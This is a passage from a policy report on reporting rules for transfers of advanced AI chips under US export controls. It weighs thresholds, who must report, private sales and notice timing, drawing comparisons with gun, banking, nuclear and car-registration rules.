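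US handgun rules have the same weakness. Under *Reporting multiple sales or other disposition of pistols and revolvers*, a regulation from the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), a licensed dealer must report selling two or more handguns to the same unlicensed person within five consecutive business days. The report is due by close of business on the day of the sale that triggers it. Prince Law's *When as an FFL do you have to complete a multiple handgun* (2011) explains that the dealer must file again if the buyer returns within five days for another handgun. The purchases are legal but must be reported because, according to ATF, they can be a sign of trafficking, especially if one of the guns soon turns up at a crime. But each dealer counts only its own sales, so a buyer can avoid a report by buying one handgun from each of two dealers. Buying one on a Monday and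 another from the same dealer the following Monday also avoids a report.

US banks have long had to report cash transactions of more than $10,000, and a bank must add up all the cash it knows the same person has deposited in one business day. Federal law also bans structuring, which means splitting up transactions to avoid the report. Someone who deposits $9,000 on each of three days may therefore be committing a crime, even though each day's total is below the threshold and even if the money was obtained legally.

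A similar ban for chips would cover the seller who spreads out sales and the buyer who uses five suppliers, whatever period the rule used. But investigators would have to show that the parties split the order to avoid a report, and a buyer can have ordinary reasons to order in stages. Investigators would also have to notice the pattern when the records might be spread over five companies in three countries, whereas a bank has a record of every deposit in its customer's account. A ban on structuring would therefore be more useful as an addition to a low threshold than as a way to make up for a high one.

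### The volume exemption in the AI Diffusion Rule

BIS tried a more thorough form of aggregation in its 2025 AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required a license for advanced AI chips worldwide, with an exemption for small quantities. BIS published the rule in January. In May, shortly before companies had to comply, it announced that it would rescind the rule, so there is no evidence of how the exemption would have worked.

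The exemption allowed each owner to receive up to 26.9 million TPP per calendar year, or about 1,700 H100s. According to the regulatory text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), "owner" meant the ultimate parent company and the limit counted shipments from all exporters, so a buyer could not get a larger allowance by using several sellers or ordering through subsidiaries. The buyer had to certify that it was within the limit and notify BIS when it reached the limit. The exporter had to send BIS a copy of the certification within 30 days of shipping.

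In effect, BIS made the buyer responsible for the total, because only the buyer knew about all its purchases. This works for an honest company, but a smuggler could lie, or set up two shell companies with no visible connection and split the 2,400 H100s between them. Each shell would receive about 19 million TPP, well within the limit.

The exemption had a second, much lower threshold. Exporters had to notify BIS before any shipment of 3.2 million TPP, about 200 H100s or 25 servers. The rule's preamble described this as "more than 3,200,000", but the regulation omitted "more than", which matters for a shipment of exactly that size. A shipment the size of the invented lot would have been small enough for the exemption but four times the size that required notice. The reseller couldn't have used the exemption, though, because the exemption excluded sales through distributors and transfers within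 a country.

BIS chose the annual limit with AI training in mind. *New BIS License Type C75*, a notice to exporters, described the exempt quantities as well below what a company needs to train the most advanced models. This is a sensible way to decide how much one honest buyer can have without a license, but it does not account for smugglers who combine many small purchases. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposed lowering the annual limit to reduce smuggling and keeping the original limit only for chips with suitable security features.

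Since January 2026, exporters have also had to keep running totals of the chips they ship to China. An exporter's total shipments of a chip to China and Macau can't exceed half of what it has shipped to US customers for use in the United States, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026). It is therefore realistic to require large exporters to add up their shipments. This is harder for small resellers, and harder still when the total depends on other companies' sales.

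### A threshold of one chip

If even a single chip must be reported, nobody can avoid reporting by splitting an order, and nobody has to decide whose transfers to add up. The record also becomes much more useful to inspectors. Suppose a reseller buys 800 chips and an inspector later finds only 80. If the rule exempts sales of up to 100 chips to each buyer, the reseller can claim that it sold the other 720 to a dozen customers, 60 at a time, and had no duty to report them. With a threshold of one chip, the reseller would have had to report those sales, so if they weren't on record, it would have broken the rule.

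Single chips are worth tracking because, as Grunewald and Fist note, smugglers can combine small orders into much larger clusters once the chips reach China. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, argues in a brief on legal H200 sales to China that even small shipments matter because the Chinese military may use each chip directly. This is a weaker reason, since one H200 adds almost nothing to China's computing power.

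The main objection to a threshold of one chip is the reporting burden. It would cover universities, start-ups and small repair companies, many of which have never dealt with BIS. Grunewald and Fist expect reporting costs to be minor, partly because small distributors sell few enough chips to report by hand, but their estimate assumes a threshold of more than 100 items. BIS would also receive more reports with mistakes, and it has few people to follow them up. The extra work would depend partly on how often companies file, since a monthly spreadsheet is one filing however many lines it has.

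Repairs would cause many of the least useful reports. When a manufacturer replaces a faulty chip under warranty, one chip goes back and another arrives, so a strict rule could require a report for each. The handgun rule exempts guns that a dealer returns to the person who brought them in. A chip rule should still record the replacement, but it could let the owner report both serial numbers on one line.

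Shavit's exemption for buyers with small holdings is harder to exploit by spreading purchases over time, because chips count toward the limit for as long as the buyer keeps them. But a front company that ships its chips onward every month might never hold enough to lose the exemption.

A threshold of one chip seems right for sales, leases, losses, destruction and moves to another country, because a single missing report can break the record of who has the chip. A higher threshold would do less harm for moves between a company's buildings within one country, because the owner remains answerable for the chips and an inspector can ask to see them.

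## Whether the seller, the buyer or both must report

A reporting rule has to say who reports the transfers it covers. It could require a report only from the maker or exporter for the first sale, or it could require one for every sale from the seller, the buyer or both.

Who must report matters most after a chip has been sold several times. Suppose a manufacturer sells a server to a reseller, which sells it to company A. Company A sells it to B, and B sells it to C. The companies file the required reports for every sale except the last, which neither B nor C reports.

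| Who must report | Reports due for all four sales | Last holder in BIS's record | Who broke the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker or exporter | 1 | The reseller | Nobody |
| Seller | 4 | B | B, which is in the record |
| Buyer | 4 | B | C, which is not in the record |
| Both | 8 | B | B and C |

### Who knows, and who can be found

A duty on the maker or exporter would be the easiest to enforce. Nvidia and the server makers know the serial numbers and their own customers, BIS can easily find and fine them, and they depend on permission to export. But they often know little about later sales. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) explains that makers and exporters are not responsible for what happens after a distributor or reseller sells the chips on, unless they know that the reseller intends to divert them. They have to ask questions when they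 see warning signs, but they have no general duty to track the chips.

Makers could learn more through their contracts. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs New AI Chip Notification Requirement, Whistleblower Program, Researchers Say* (2025) reports that Grunewald and Fist suggested auditing distributors' sales data and barring customers from reselling chips. Auditing distributors is practical because there are only a few big ones, such as TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics. But distributors usually sell to resellers, which Avellar and Grunewald describe as numerous smaller firms all over the world. By the third resale, the maker may have no contract with the seller or the buyer.

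If the seller must report, each sale adds the buyer's name to the record. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) suggests a version of this, with producers, sellers and resellers reporting transfers to a ledger that auditors can use to detect diversion and assign liability. The seller knows what it shipped and who paid, and BIS knows who the seller is because the previous seller named it as a buyer. If B sells the server to C and reports nothing, BIS can ask B for the server, and B must produce it or explain why it can't. But the seller may know only what the buyer told it, and may hear nothing after delivery. One missing report also hides later sales. If C sells the server to D, C should report that sale, but BIS doesn't know that C has anything to sell.

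Buyers know whether the servers arrived, where they are now and who operates them. BIS already relies on this knowledge in its validated end user program, which covers data centers it has approved in advance. Avellar and Grunewald note that validated end users must keep inventory logs and report twice a year. These companies have a reason to comply because they could lose their approval, but an ordinary buyer gets nothing for reporting, and one that plans to ship its chips to China would want to stay unknown to BIS. If C doesn't report, BIS has to get C's name from B, which has broken no rule. A dishonest B could claim that it sold the server to a company that has since closed.

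If both the seller and the buyer must report, BIS can learn of a sale even when one of them doesn't report it, and can compare the two reports when both do. But honest companies would file twice as many reports, and when neither side reports a sale, BIS knows no more than it would if only the seller had to report.

### How nuclear shippers and receivers report

US companies that hold nuclear material already report transfers from both ends. They use Form 741, which the Department of Energy (DOE) and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) share, and the reports go into a national database. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear material transaction reports*, a single gram of contained plutonium, uranium-233 or uranium-235 is enough to require a report. The NRC's *Instructions for Completing Nuclear Material Transaction Reports* set out the procedure:

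1. The shipper files by the close of the next working day and sends the receiver a copy. The form identifies both sites and gives the contents and weight of each batch. Each pair of sites numbers its transactions consecutively, so a missing report can leave a visible gap.
2. The receiver files its own part within 10 days. It can accept the shipper's weights, report its own measurements, or confirm that the shipment arrived and measure it later. It then has up to 45 days from receipt for highly enriched uranium and 60 days for low-enriched uranium.
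3. The companies compare the two sets of figures. If the difference is statistically significant, they have to resolve it and correct the cause. They may have to check seals, reweigh containers or test the material.
4. Either company can correct its report later. The other has 10 days to respond, but it can acknowledge the correction without changing its own figures.

Neither company has to adopt the other's figures, so the database can hold two different accounts of the same shipment. This helps investigators, who can see what each side claimed.

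Letting the receiver accept the shipper's weights is a weakness, because two matching reports may contain one measurement and one copy. Chips are easier to check than uranium because serial numbers either match or don't, and the buyer needs no laboratory to read them. BIS could withhold the seller's list until the buyer has filed its own, so that the buyer would have to look at the servers. In the private sale of 35 servers from the invented example, the seller would list 280 chips. If the buyer listed only 272, BIS could work out which server was missing, but not whether the seller had kept it, the carrier had lost it or the buyer had hidden it.

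Form 741 works partly because the companies that file it have licenses, which many chip resellers don't have. When the other party to a transfer doesn't have to file, the licensed company fills in both parts. The form also relies less on reports from both companies when material crosses a border. A US company that imports nuclear material completes both parts, but it has to test the material itself. When a US company exports material, the database normally creates the receiver's part from the shipper's figures. The shipper enters the foreign company's figures only if they differ significantly from its own.

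The International Atomic Energy Agency makes up for some of this by matching the US data with reports from other countries. No comparable agency collects reports on chips. If a US company sold servers to a Malaysian buyer, BIS would get an independent second report only if the buyer filed one. The June 2026 amendment in the US House of Representatives might not let BIS require that report, since it doesn't clearly cover buyers that keep their chips.

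### What a second report can catch

The main advantage of dual reporting is that a liar can avoid detection only if the other party tells the same lie, which is hard to arrange when that party is honest. Suppose a reseller sells 280 chips to a smuggler but tells BIS that a university bought them. When BIS asked the university to confirm the purchase, the university would deny it. Dual reporting would also catch a buyer that received 280 chips but reported only 240, and innocent mistakes such as a wrong serial number or a forgotten report.

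Requiring both the seller and the buyer to report fails when the same people control both companies, because they can file two false reports that match. They may not need to lie. In the case of the Malaysian shell company, the seller would have reported the sale and the shell company would have confirmed delivery, and both reports would have been true. If the smugglers had wanted a different name on the record before they moved the chips, they could have sold the chips on paper to a second shell company and filed both reports themselves.

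BIS can't tell whether two reports are independent if it doesn't know who owns the companies. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, describes this problem at Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company under investigation. Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025, and C4ADS found a network of ultimate owners who may have ties to China. Matching reports from Megaspeed and its supplier would confirm that the hardware had arrived, but would not show who controlled it.

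Even when the seller and buyer are separate companies, their employees can help smugglers. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that an executive and another senior employee of the server maker took part in the smuggling. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the indictment describes dummy servers with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, which stood in for servers that had already gone to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the data center's local law firm during an inspection. A buyer's report compiled from those stickers would have matched the seller's list.

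Evidence from outside the sale is more useful in these cases. C4ADS used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company records to identify 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million, a tiny part of the estimated trade, but C4ADS found them without any transfer reports from the chips' owners.

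Carriers could provide another check. *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), proposes that chips travel only with preapproved logistics companies, which would tell BIS about any shipment the recipient had not received in time. This would help when chips disappear on the way to the buyer, but it would not have helped with the Malaysian shell company, whose chips arrived as planned.

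A second report is still worth having because it would catch mistakes and many simple frauds. Smugglers would also have to file a false report in a second company's name or recruit an accomplice. But BIS shouldn't treat two matching reports as proof of a chip's location.

### Giving the seller a reason to report

California gives car sellers a good reason to report a sale. According to the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) in *Notice of Transfer and Release of Liability*, the seller has five days to report the sale to the DMV, including the date, the vehicle's details and the buyer's name and address. Once the DMV has this information, the buyer is responsible for any later parking tickets, traffic violations or civil lawsuits. A seller who doesn't know the buyer's name can write "unknown", but may lose this protection if the DMV can't update its record.

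When a car is sold in California, the seller's notice doesn't transfer it, and only the buyer's application can remove the seller's name from the vehicle record. The California DMV's *How To* guide to changing ownership allows 10 days for this update, and a DMV checklist puts the penalty for taking more than 30 days at $15. Buyers probably care more about having the car in their own name than about avoiding the $15 penalty.

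The system works because a car seller who doesn't report the sale may receive the buyer's tickets. Chip sellers don't have this incentive, because a seller that doesn't know about a diversion generally isn't liable for it. To create a similar incentive, BIS would first have to make the last reported holder of each chip responsible for it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes making the latest holder in the chain of custody responsible for a diverted chip, to encourage companies to detect and discourage diversion. This would also encourage them to report their sales quickly.

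Holding a company fully liable for someone else's smuggling because it filed a late report seems too harsh. A milder rule would require the last reported holder to produce the chip or show where it went, and would fine a holder that could do neither. A complete transfer report would end that obligation.

California releases the seller without waiting for the buyer to confirm the sale. This would be risky for chips, because a seller could name a buyer that didn't exist. BIS could instead release the seller when the buyer confirms delivery. The seller would then have a reason to make sure the buyer reported, for example by refusing to hand over the servers until the buyer had an account with BIS. If the buyer took the servers and refused to confirm, the seller should be able to prove delivery with signed papers or other evidence.

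The release would also have to be narrow, since a shell company would readily confirm delivery. It should end the seller's duty to account for the chips, but it shouldn't protect a seller that knew its customer was a front for smugglers.

### Leased chips

Deciding who must report is harder when chips are leased. A bank or an investor can buy servers and lease them to a cloud company, which then decides where to keep them. Grunewald and Fist's draft rule makes the previous owner report changes of location, so if the cloud company moved the servers to another country, the owner would have to report a move it might not know about.

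Under the nuclear rules, the company that has the material files the report. The NRC instructions require a report when material moves between sites with different reporting symbols, and the form records ownership only as a code. Companies must report even on material they have leased or borrowed from the DOE. California's rules for cars are partly similar. A California DMV manual says that either the registered owner or the person in physical possession of the car must file the sale notice. The DMV also records lenders separately from registered owners.

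A chip registry should likewise record both the owner and the lessee, and the lessee should file the reports while it has the chips. When the reseller in the invented example leases 30 servers to the Malaysian cloud company, it would report the handover and the cloud company would confirm it. BIS would then learn the lessee's name from a company already in its record. During the lease, the cloud company would report any move, loss, destruction or sublease, and the reseller would report only if it sold the servers. At the end of the lease, the cloud company would report the return and the reseller would confirm it.

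The advantage of making the owner file throughout the lease is that the owner may be a large company, which BIS can find and fine more easily than a small lessee. But the owner's reports would mostly repeat what the lessee had told it, and a lessee that had sold the servers to a smuggler would be unlikely to tell the owner. The owner would be more useful as a backup. It should have to tell BIS if it discovers that the lessee has moved or lost the servers without reporting it, and the lease can give it the right to inspect them.

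Some leases involve a third company, which runs and guards the building where the lessee keeps the servers. The lessor, the lessee and this company could each claim that another was supposed to report. To prevent this, BIS could adapt the nuclear system's reporting symbols by giving each site an account number. Before the servers arrive, the companies would have to name one of themselves as responsible for reporting.

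## Private sales between unlicensed owners

Many chip owners have no license that could be revoked, and a used server can pass between two companies that have never dealt with BIS. US gun law has the same gap. Licensed dealers must record every sale, but in most states their customers can resell the guns without telling anyone. Some states have extended the dealers' duties to private sales, and researchers have measured how many owners complied.

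### Why a gun trace stops at the first buyer

The United States has no national register of ordinary guns. Dealers must keep records of their gun sales and buyers, but federal law bars the government from collecting these records in a central repository, according to Giffords, a group that campaigns for stricter gun laws. When police recover a gun, ATF identifies the manufacturer or importer from the gun's markings, then follows the records of wholesalers and dealers to the last known retail buyer, according to its *National Tracing Center Fact Sheet* (2025). Dealers that close must send ATF their records within 30 days. ATF's *Crime Gun Tracing Updates and New Analysis* reports that the agency used records from closed dealers to complete 46 percent of the traces requested in 2022 and 2023.

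In 2023, ATF found a buyer for about 80 percent of the guns that police recovered in the United States and asked it to trace. But the buyer and the final possessor were different people for 81 percent of the roughly 566,000 guns from 2022 and 2023 for which ATF knew both. ATF's *General Findings*, from a report on guns traced in 1999, gives 89 percent.

A gun's trail stops at the retail buyer because federal law does not require unlicensed sellers to check their buyers or keep records. It also doesn't require owners to write down a gun's serial number or report a theft, although dealers must report thefts within 48 hours. The retail buyer may have sold the gun, lent it, given it away, lost it to a thief, or bought it on a criminal's behalf. To find out what happened, investigators have to interview one owner after another, which ATF says is too much work to do for every gun crime.

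A chip rule that left the records with sellers would work even less well than gun tracing. A gun trace begins when police recover a gun, which they do hundreds of thousands of times a year. US officials can't walk into a Chinese data center and read the serial numbers, so few smuggled chips would prompt a trace. Resellers abroad may also close without handing over their records. BIS would need reports of transfers as they happen, while the people involved are still easy to find.

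### What happened when states covered private sales

A background check compares a gun buyer's details with records of people who may not own guns. Federal law requires one when a licensed dealer sells a gun, and some states also require one for private sales, usually through a dealer. Like a chip transfer report, a check on a private sale depends on the owner involving the authorities when the sale could easily go ahead without them.

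Miller, Hepburn and Azrael (2017), in *Firearm Acquisition Without Background Checks*, used a national survey of 1,613 gun owners from 2015. Among those who had acquired their latest gun in the previous two years, 22 percent said they had done so without a check. The figures for private purchases were much higher:

| Private purchases in the previous two years | Share without a check | 95% confidence interval |
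|---|---|---|
| All states | 50% | 35–65% |
| States that regulated private sales | 26% | 5–47% |
| Other states | 57% | 40–75% |

This suggests that the state laws had some effect but that a substantial minority of buyers still skipped the check. The intervals are wide, so the true share who skipped it in the regulated states could be anywhere from one in twenty to nearly half. Buyers may also not want to admit to an illegal purchase, which would make compliance in those states look better than it was.

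Later surveys found similar gaps. California has required checks on private sales since 1991. In a 2018 survey there, 17 percent of owners who had bought their latest gun in the state since 1991 reported no check, according to The Journalist's Resource. In a 2019 national survey, the share was 22 percent in states that require checks, according to *A synthetic control study of the effects of comprehensive background check policies* (Charbonneau, McCort and colleagues, 2026). These figures include guns bought from dealers, who nearly always run checks, so the share for private sales alone was presumably higher.

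Castillo-Carniglia, Kagawa and colleagues (2018), in *Comprehensive background check policy and firearm background checks in three US states*, counted background checks rather than surveying owners. They studied Delaware and Colorado, which extended checks to private sales in July 2013, and Washington, which did so in December 2014. For each state, they built a "synthetic control", a weighted average of states without such laws that closely matched the state's rate of checks before the law. They used the control's later rate to estimate what the state's rate would have been without the law.

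They expected checks to rise by about 27 percent. If 37 of every 100 gun transfers are private and 57 percent of those skip the check, about 21 transfers go unchecked, and checking them too would add 21 checks to the existing 79.

In Delaware, checks rose by 22 to 34 percent, depending on the type of gun. Colorado and Washington showed no detectable change. To test whether Delaware's rise could be due to chance, Castillo-Carniglia and colleagues ran the same calculation on 29 states that had passed no such law. None had a change in checks for rifles and shotguns as large as Delaware's, and only two had a larger change for handguns.

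Open defiance may explain part of the failure. Opponents of Washington's law held an "I will not comply" rally at the state capitol, where they exchanged guns without checks, and the police announced they would not arrest anyone for it. In Colorado, many county law enforcement officials reportedly said they would not enforce the law, and some dealers declined to process private sales.

Another possible explanation is that private sales were too rare in these states for the law to make a visible difference, even if sellers complied. In Colorado they made up about 5 percent of handgun checks after the law took effect, and the study could not detect an increase smaller than that. But this figure doesn't settle the matter, because private sales would also make up a small share of checks if most private sellers ignored the law.

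*Effect on background checks of newly-enacted comprehensive background check policies* (Castillo-Carniglia, Webster and Wintemute, 2019) extended the data to the end of 2018 and added Oregon. Handgun checks in Oregon rose by 18 percent, although two of the 27 comparison states had a larger change without any new law. Washington still showed no clear overall effect, but private sales grew from 1.3 percent of its checks in the first year to 4.8 percent in the last. Some owners may have needed time to learn about the law or get used to it.

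Researchers have had even more trouble finding an effect on crime. Charbonneau and colleagues studied gun robberies and assaults in five states and found no clear change. They estimated that gun robberies rose by an average of 0.5 per 100,000 people, with an interval from a decrease of 9.7 to an increase of 8.4. The usual rate was about 30, so the laws could have cut gun robberies by almost a third without the study detecting it.

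*Universal Background Checks, Permit Requirements, and Firearm Homicide Rates* (Siegel, 2024) compared 48 states and found lower gun homicide rates in those that required a permit to buy a gun, but not in those that only required background checks on all sales. States with permit laws may differ in other ways that affect homicide, so this doesn't prove that the permits were responsible. But a permit does make private sales easier to police, because the buyer has already applied to the authorities and an honest seller only has to ask for the document.

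### Canada's long-gun registry

Canada went further than any of these states. A 1995 law required people to register their rifles and shotguns, and gave them until 2003 to register those they already owned. When a registered gun changed hands, even privately, the authorities recorded the transfer and issued the buyer a new certificate.

The costs became a scandal. The government had expected to spend C$119 million and recover all but C$2 million of it in fees. In 2002, Canada's Auditor General reported that the cost would exceed C$1 billion by 2004–05, while fees would bring in only about C$140 million. The C$1 billion covered the whole firearms program, including licenses for gun owners, so it overstates the cost of the long-gun registry. Running the registry cost much less than setting up the program. A 2010 evaluation for the Royal Canadian Mounted Police estimated that ending long-gun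 registration would save less than C$4 million a year.

Compliance with Canada's long-gun registry is harder to judge. The registry eventually listed about seven million guns, but nobody knew what share was missing because nobody knew how many there were in the country. Several provinces refused to prosecute people who hadn't registered, and from 2006 a federal amnesty protected many of those owners. Parliament abolished the registry in 2012, and the government destroyed the records. Quebec went to court to keep its share of the records, lost in 2015 and later set up its own registry. Since 2022, private sellers throughout Canada have had to confirm with the federal authorities that a buyer's license is valid, but this does not register the gun.

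A chip registry could avoid the worst of these problems. The Canadian government had to collect data from about two million owners, many of whom resented the request, whereas BIS could get most serial numbers from a few manufacturers. Factory output would also give BIS a total count, which Canada never had. The greater risk is that the authorities would stop enforcing the rule, as several provinces did. Chip owners are too few to swing an election, but some are large companies that could lobby against enforcement.

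### How far AI chips resemble guns

These failures occur partly because guns have many owners, are cheap, last a long time, and don't require their owners to rely on the manufacturer after the sale. AI chips differ in all these ways when a large data-center operator owns them, but less so when a small company buys a used server.

| Feature of guns | Large data-center operators | Small buyers of used servers |
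|---|---|---|
| Many owners | Few, and chipmakers know them | Unknown number, spread over many countries |
| Low value | Orders worth millions of dollars | Still expensive, but cheaper as the chips age |
| Long life | About five or six years before replacement | Several more years of use |
| No need for the maker | Need repairs, updates and new chips | Can often manage without |

About a third of US adults own a gun, according to Pew Research Center (2024), but ownership is concentrated. *New study finds 1 in 5 US gun owners* (Medical Xpress, 2017) cites an estimate that 3 percent of the population owned half of the 265 million privately owned guns in 2015. Even perfect records for that 3 percent would have left more than 130 million guns unaccounted for. Chip ownership is also concentrated. BIS could learn where most chips are from a few dozen large operators, but smugglers need only a small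 part of the rest. The Malaysian shell company's 2,400 H100s would be a tiny share of a big cloud company's inventory.

The high price of chips makes it easier to get careless owners to report sales, but not criminals. A dealer's fee and a trip to the shop add noticeably to the cost of selling a gun worth a few hundred dollars. A server with eight H100s was worth about $400,000 at the price in the Malaysian case, so an honest seller would hardly notice the cost of a report. But that price also gives a smuggler far more reason to break the rule than most private gun sellers have.

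Guns can work for decades, so a law that covers only new sales leaves a huge stock of older guns uncovered for years. Large operators replace AI chips much faster, so a registry that started with new chips could cover most of the valuable ones within five or six years. But large operators often sell their old chips to small buyers, who are harder to track. A five-year-old chip may still be worth smuggling for a Chinese company that can't get newer ones.

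Gun owners depend so little on manufacturers that some build their own guns. *Privately made firearm in the US* surveyed owners of these guns, and about 31 percent of those who had acquired one in the past two years said it had no serial number, although this figure comes from only 40 owners. Nobody can make an advanced AI chip at home. A large operator also depends on the manufacturer for repairs, software updates and its next order, so BIS could hurt it by cutting off its access to these. A small buyer may need none of them, because it can run an old server with software it already has and take a faulty card to an independent repair shop.

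Large operators have good reasons to comply, so the evidence from guns is of little use in predicting their behavior. It is much more relevant to small buyers, and it suggests they would be unlikely to report private sales just because the law required it.

### Three remedies

BIS could require owners of controlled chips to sell them through a licensed dealer. If the reseller in the invented example sold its 35 servers to the second Malaysian company, a dealer would read the 280 serial numbers, identify the buyer and file the report. BIS would supervise a limited number of dealers and could revoke their licenses. Large operators could qualify for their own licenses and keep selling directly.

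Routing private sales through a licensed dealer still depends on the unlicensed owner choosing to go to one. The state gun laws depend on the same choice, and in Colorado and Washington the number of background checks barely changed. Some Colorado dealers also refused to take part, so a chip rule would have to oblige dealers to process private sales or let them charge enough to make it worthwhile. Some licensed dealers are also corrupt, and ATF lists them among the channels for gun trafficking.

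BIS could strengthen this remedy by borrowing from the permit laws. Every buyer would have to open an account with BIS before receiving a controlled chip, and a seller that delivered to a company without one would be breaking the law, whatever the buyer had told it. This would remove the excuse that the seller didn't know who the buyer was. A shell company could still open an account, but BIS would have a name to investigate before the chips moved.

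The rule already suggested for reported sales, that the last registered owner must produce the chip or show where it went, would also help with private sales. Chip owners could not then use an excuse that gun owners have. A gun's first buyer can tell investigators that he sold it years ago to a man whose name he has forgotten, and in most states he has broken no law by keeping no record.

Theft makes this rule difficult to design. If reporting a theft ends the owner's responsibility, smugglers will falsely report thefts. If it doesn't, companies that have been robbed will be held responsible for someone else's crime. BIS could require a police report and an inspection of the site, but it has few inspectors abroad. The rule is also weakest against shell companies, where BIS needs it most, because they can disappear along with the chips, while a large operator has assets and a reputation to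 protect.

Nvidia and the server makers could also refuse to support unregistered chips. Before repairing a card, replacing a part or providing an update, they would look up the chip's serial number and check that the customer was the registered holder. A gunmaker has no comparable leverage over the owner of a gun it sold 20 years ago. This would work best against companies that want to run their servers for years under a service contract.

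Owners of smuggled chips can manage without official support. In July 2025, Reuters reported that about a dozen small companies in China were repairing restricted Nvidia AI chips. Many updates are ordinary downloads, so a customer in China can get them from someone with a registered chip. Refusing to support unregistered chips would make smuggled hardware less reliable and somewhat less valuable, but it would still be usable unless the chips themselves checked the register before running.

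Withholding support from unregistered servers could also punish an innocent buyer. A university might buy a used server in good faith and discover only when a card failed that an earlier owner had never registered its purchase. To prevent this, BIS could let buyers look up a serial number before they paid, much as a car buyer can check for an outstanding loan. A buyer that had already paid could regain support by registering the server and naming the seller, which would give it a reason to tell BIS about the unreported sale.

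## Notice before a transfer or a report after it

When a company must report a transfer determines what BIS can still do about it. The table lists the five kinds of timing rule that governments use, and each gives the government a power that it loses under the next.

| Timing rule | How it works | What the government can do that it can't do under the next rule |
|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | The transfer has to wait until the government says yes | Hold up the transfer simply by not answering |
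| Advance notice with a power to object | The company gives notice and can go ahead after a fixed period unless the government objects | Stop the transfer, if it acts in time |
| Advance notice without a power to object | The company gives notice, waits and then goes ahead | Inspect the chips, question the parties or warn customs before anything moves |
| Prompt reporting | The company reports within days of the transfer | Visit the new holder while the chips are probably still there |
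| Periodic reporting | The company lists its transfers at set intervals, such as once a year | No next rule; it can still count chips and look for patterns |

Suppose a reseller in Japan, where no license is needed, delivers 35 servers to another Japanese company on June 1, and the buyer ships them to China on June 22. If the seller had to give 30 days' notice, BIS would know about the sale by May 2. If the seller had to report by the next business day, as US holders of dangerous radioactive sources do, BIS would have nearly three weeks to find the servers in Japan. With a one-month deadline, like the one Grunewald and Fist propose, the report could arrive on July 1, after the servers had left. An annual report due 90 days after the end of the year could arrive the following March.

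### Malaysia's permit and notice rule

Malaysia's Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) introduced export controls on AI chips on July 14, 2025, but its documents are inconsistent about who must give 30 days' notice.

Under MITI's *Directive of the Strategic Trade Controller No. 1/2025* (2025), anyone who intends to export an advanced AI chip, tranship it or bring it through Malaysia in transit must notify the ministry at least 30 days ahead. The duty applies only if they know, or have reasonable grounds to suspect, that the chip is meant for a "restricted activity". This means work that supports weapons of mass destruction or their delivery systems, or transactions with people who do such work.

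MITI's other documents are broader. Its press statement from the same day, *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025), announced that all exports, transhipments and transits of these chips need a permit. MITI's *Industry Guideline in Compliance to Directive of Strategic Trade Controller No.1/2025* asks companies for an assessment form 30 days ahead if a chip meets the technical specification or they can't tell whether it does. Officials then tell the company by email whether it needs a permit.

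Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025) concludes that, on a plain reading, only people who know or suspect a weapons link must give notice, but leaves open whether Malaysia's trade ministry (MITI) will ask everyone for it. Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips* points out that the directive isn't limited to US-origin chips, and finds it unclear how closely MITI will scrutinize sales to Chinese technology companies that want the chips for ordinary AI work. In July 2026, Malaysia described the measure to the World Trade Organization as non-automatic export licensing (*Malaysia #11044 (v.1)*, 2026). That description fits a requirement that everyone give notice, although the entry doesn't say who must do so.

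A careful exporter will probably follow the guideline, because even an unintentional breach of the notice duty can bring a fine of up to 10 million ringgit. In practice, the duty is closer to prior approval than to advance notice. The exporter may wait longer than 30 days, because neither the directive nor the guideline sets a deadline for MITI to reply, and an exporter that needs a permit has to apply for it after MITI's decision.

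None of these documents covers sales within Malaysia. In the hypothetical case of 100 servers, a reseller following the guideline would send MITI a form before moving 30 servers to Japan, but nothing for the lease or the private sale. The guideline would also have applied to the Malaysian shell company that shipped 2,400 H100s to China. That company would be unlikely to have sent the form, but if MITI requires a permit for every shipment, Malaysian customs would presumably have grounds to seize chips that leave without a permit.

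### The 25-day notice in US export rules

One exception in the EAR, License Exception Notified Advanced Computing (NAC), requires companies to notify the US government before a shipment and lets the government object. Companies can use it to ship some controlled chips, without a license, to China and other countries under a US arms embargo, or to companies that are based there or have an ultimate parent there. It covers less powerful data-center chips and powerful chips designed for other uses, such as gaming, but not the H200.

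Under *Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA)* from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the exporter or reexporter must notify BIS at least 25 calendar days before shipment. BIS can respond within that time by requiring a license. If the exporter hears nothing, it checks BIS's tracking system on the 25th day to see whether it can ship or must apply for a license. An approved exporter gets a confirmation number to enter in its export filing.

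One notice can cover repeated shipments of the same item to the same end user, so a regular customer doesn't have to wait each time. The shipments can't exceed the quantity and value stated in the notice, but the exporter can base those figures on expected sales. The 25-day wait pauses when the government runs out of funding or BIS's system fails for several days. A funding gap as long as the 43-day shutdown in late 2025 could extend the wait to 68 days.

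The companion exception, Advanced Computing Authorized, requires no notice. It covers the same kinds of chips when they go to most other countries or are transferred within China. BIS therefore gets 25 days to examine a sale to the first Chinese buyer but gets no advance notice if that buyer resells the chips to another company in China.

### Thirty days for chemical weapons agents

The Chemical Weapons Convention is an example of advance notice without a power to object. Its Schedule 1 lists chemicals that have served as weapons or easily could, and that have few if any peaceful uses, according to *Controlled Chemicals* from the OPCW, the organization that carries out the treaty. The treaty's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* requires both the sending and receiving states to notify the OPCW's Technical Secretariat at least 30 days before a transfer of these chemicals.

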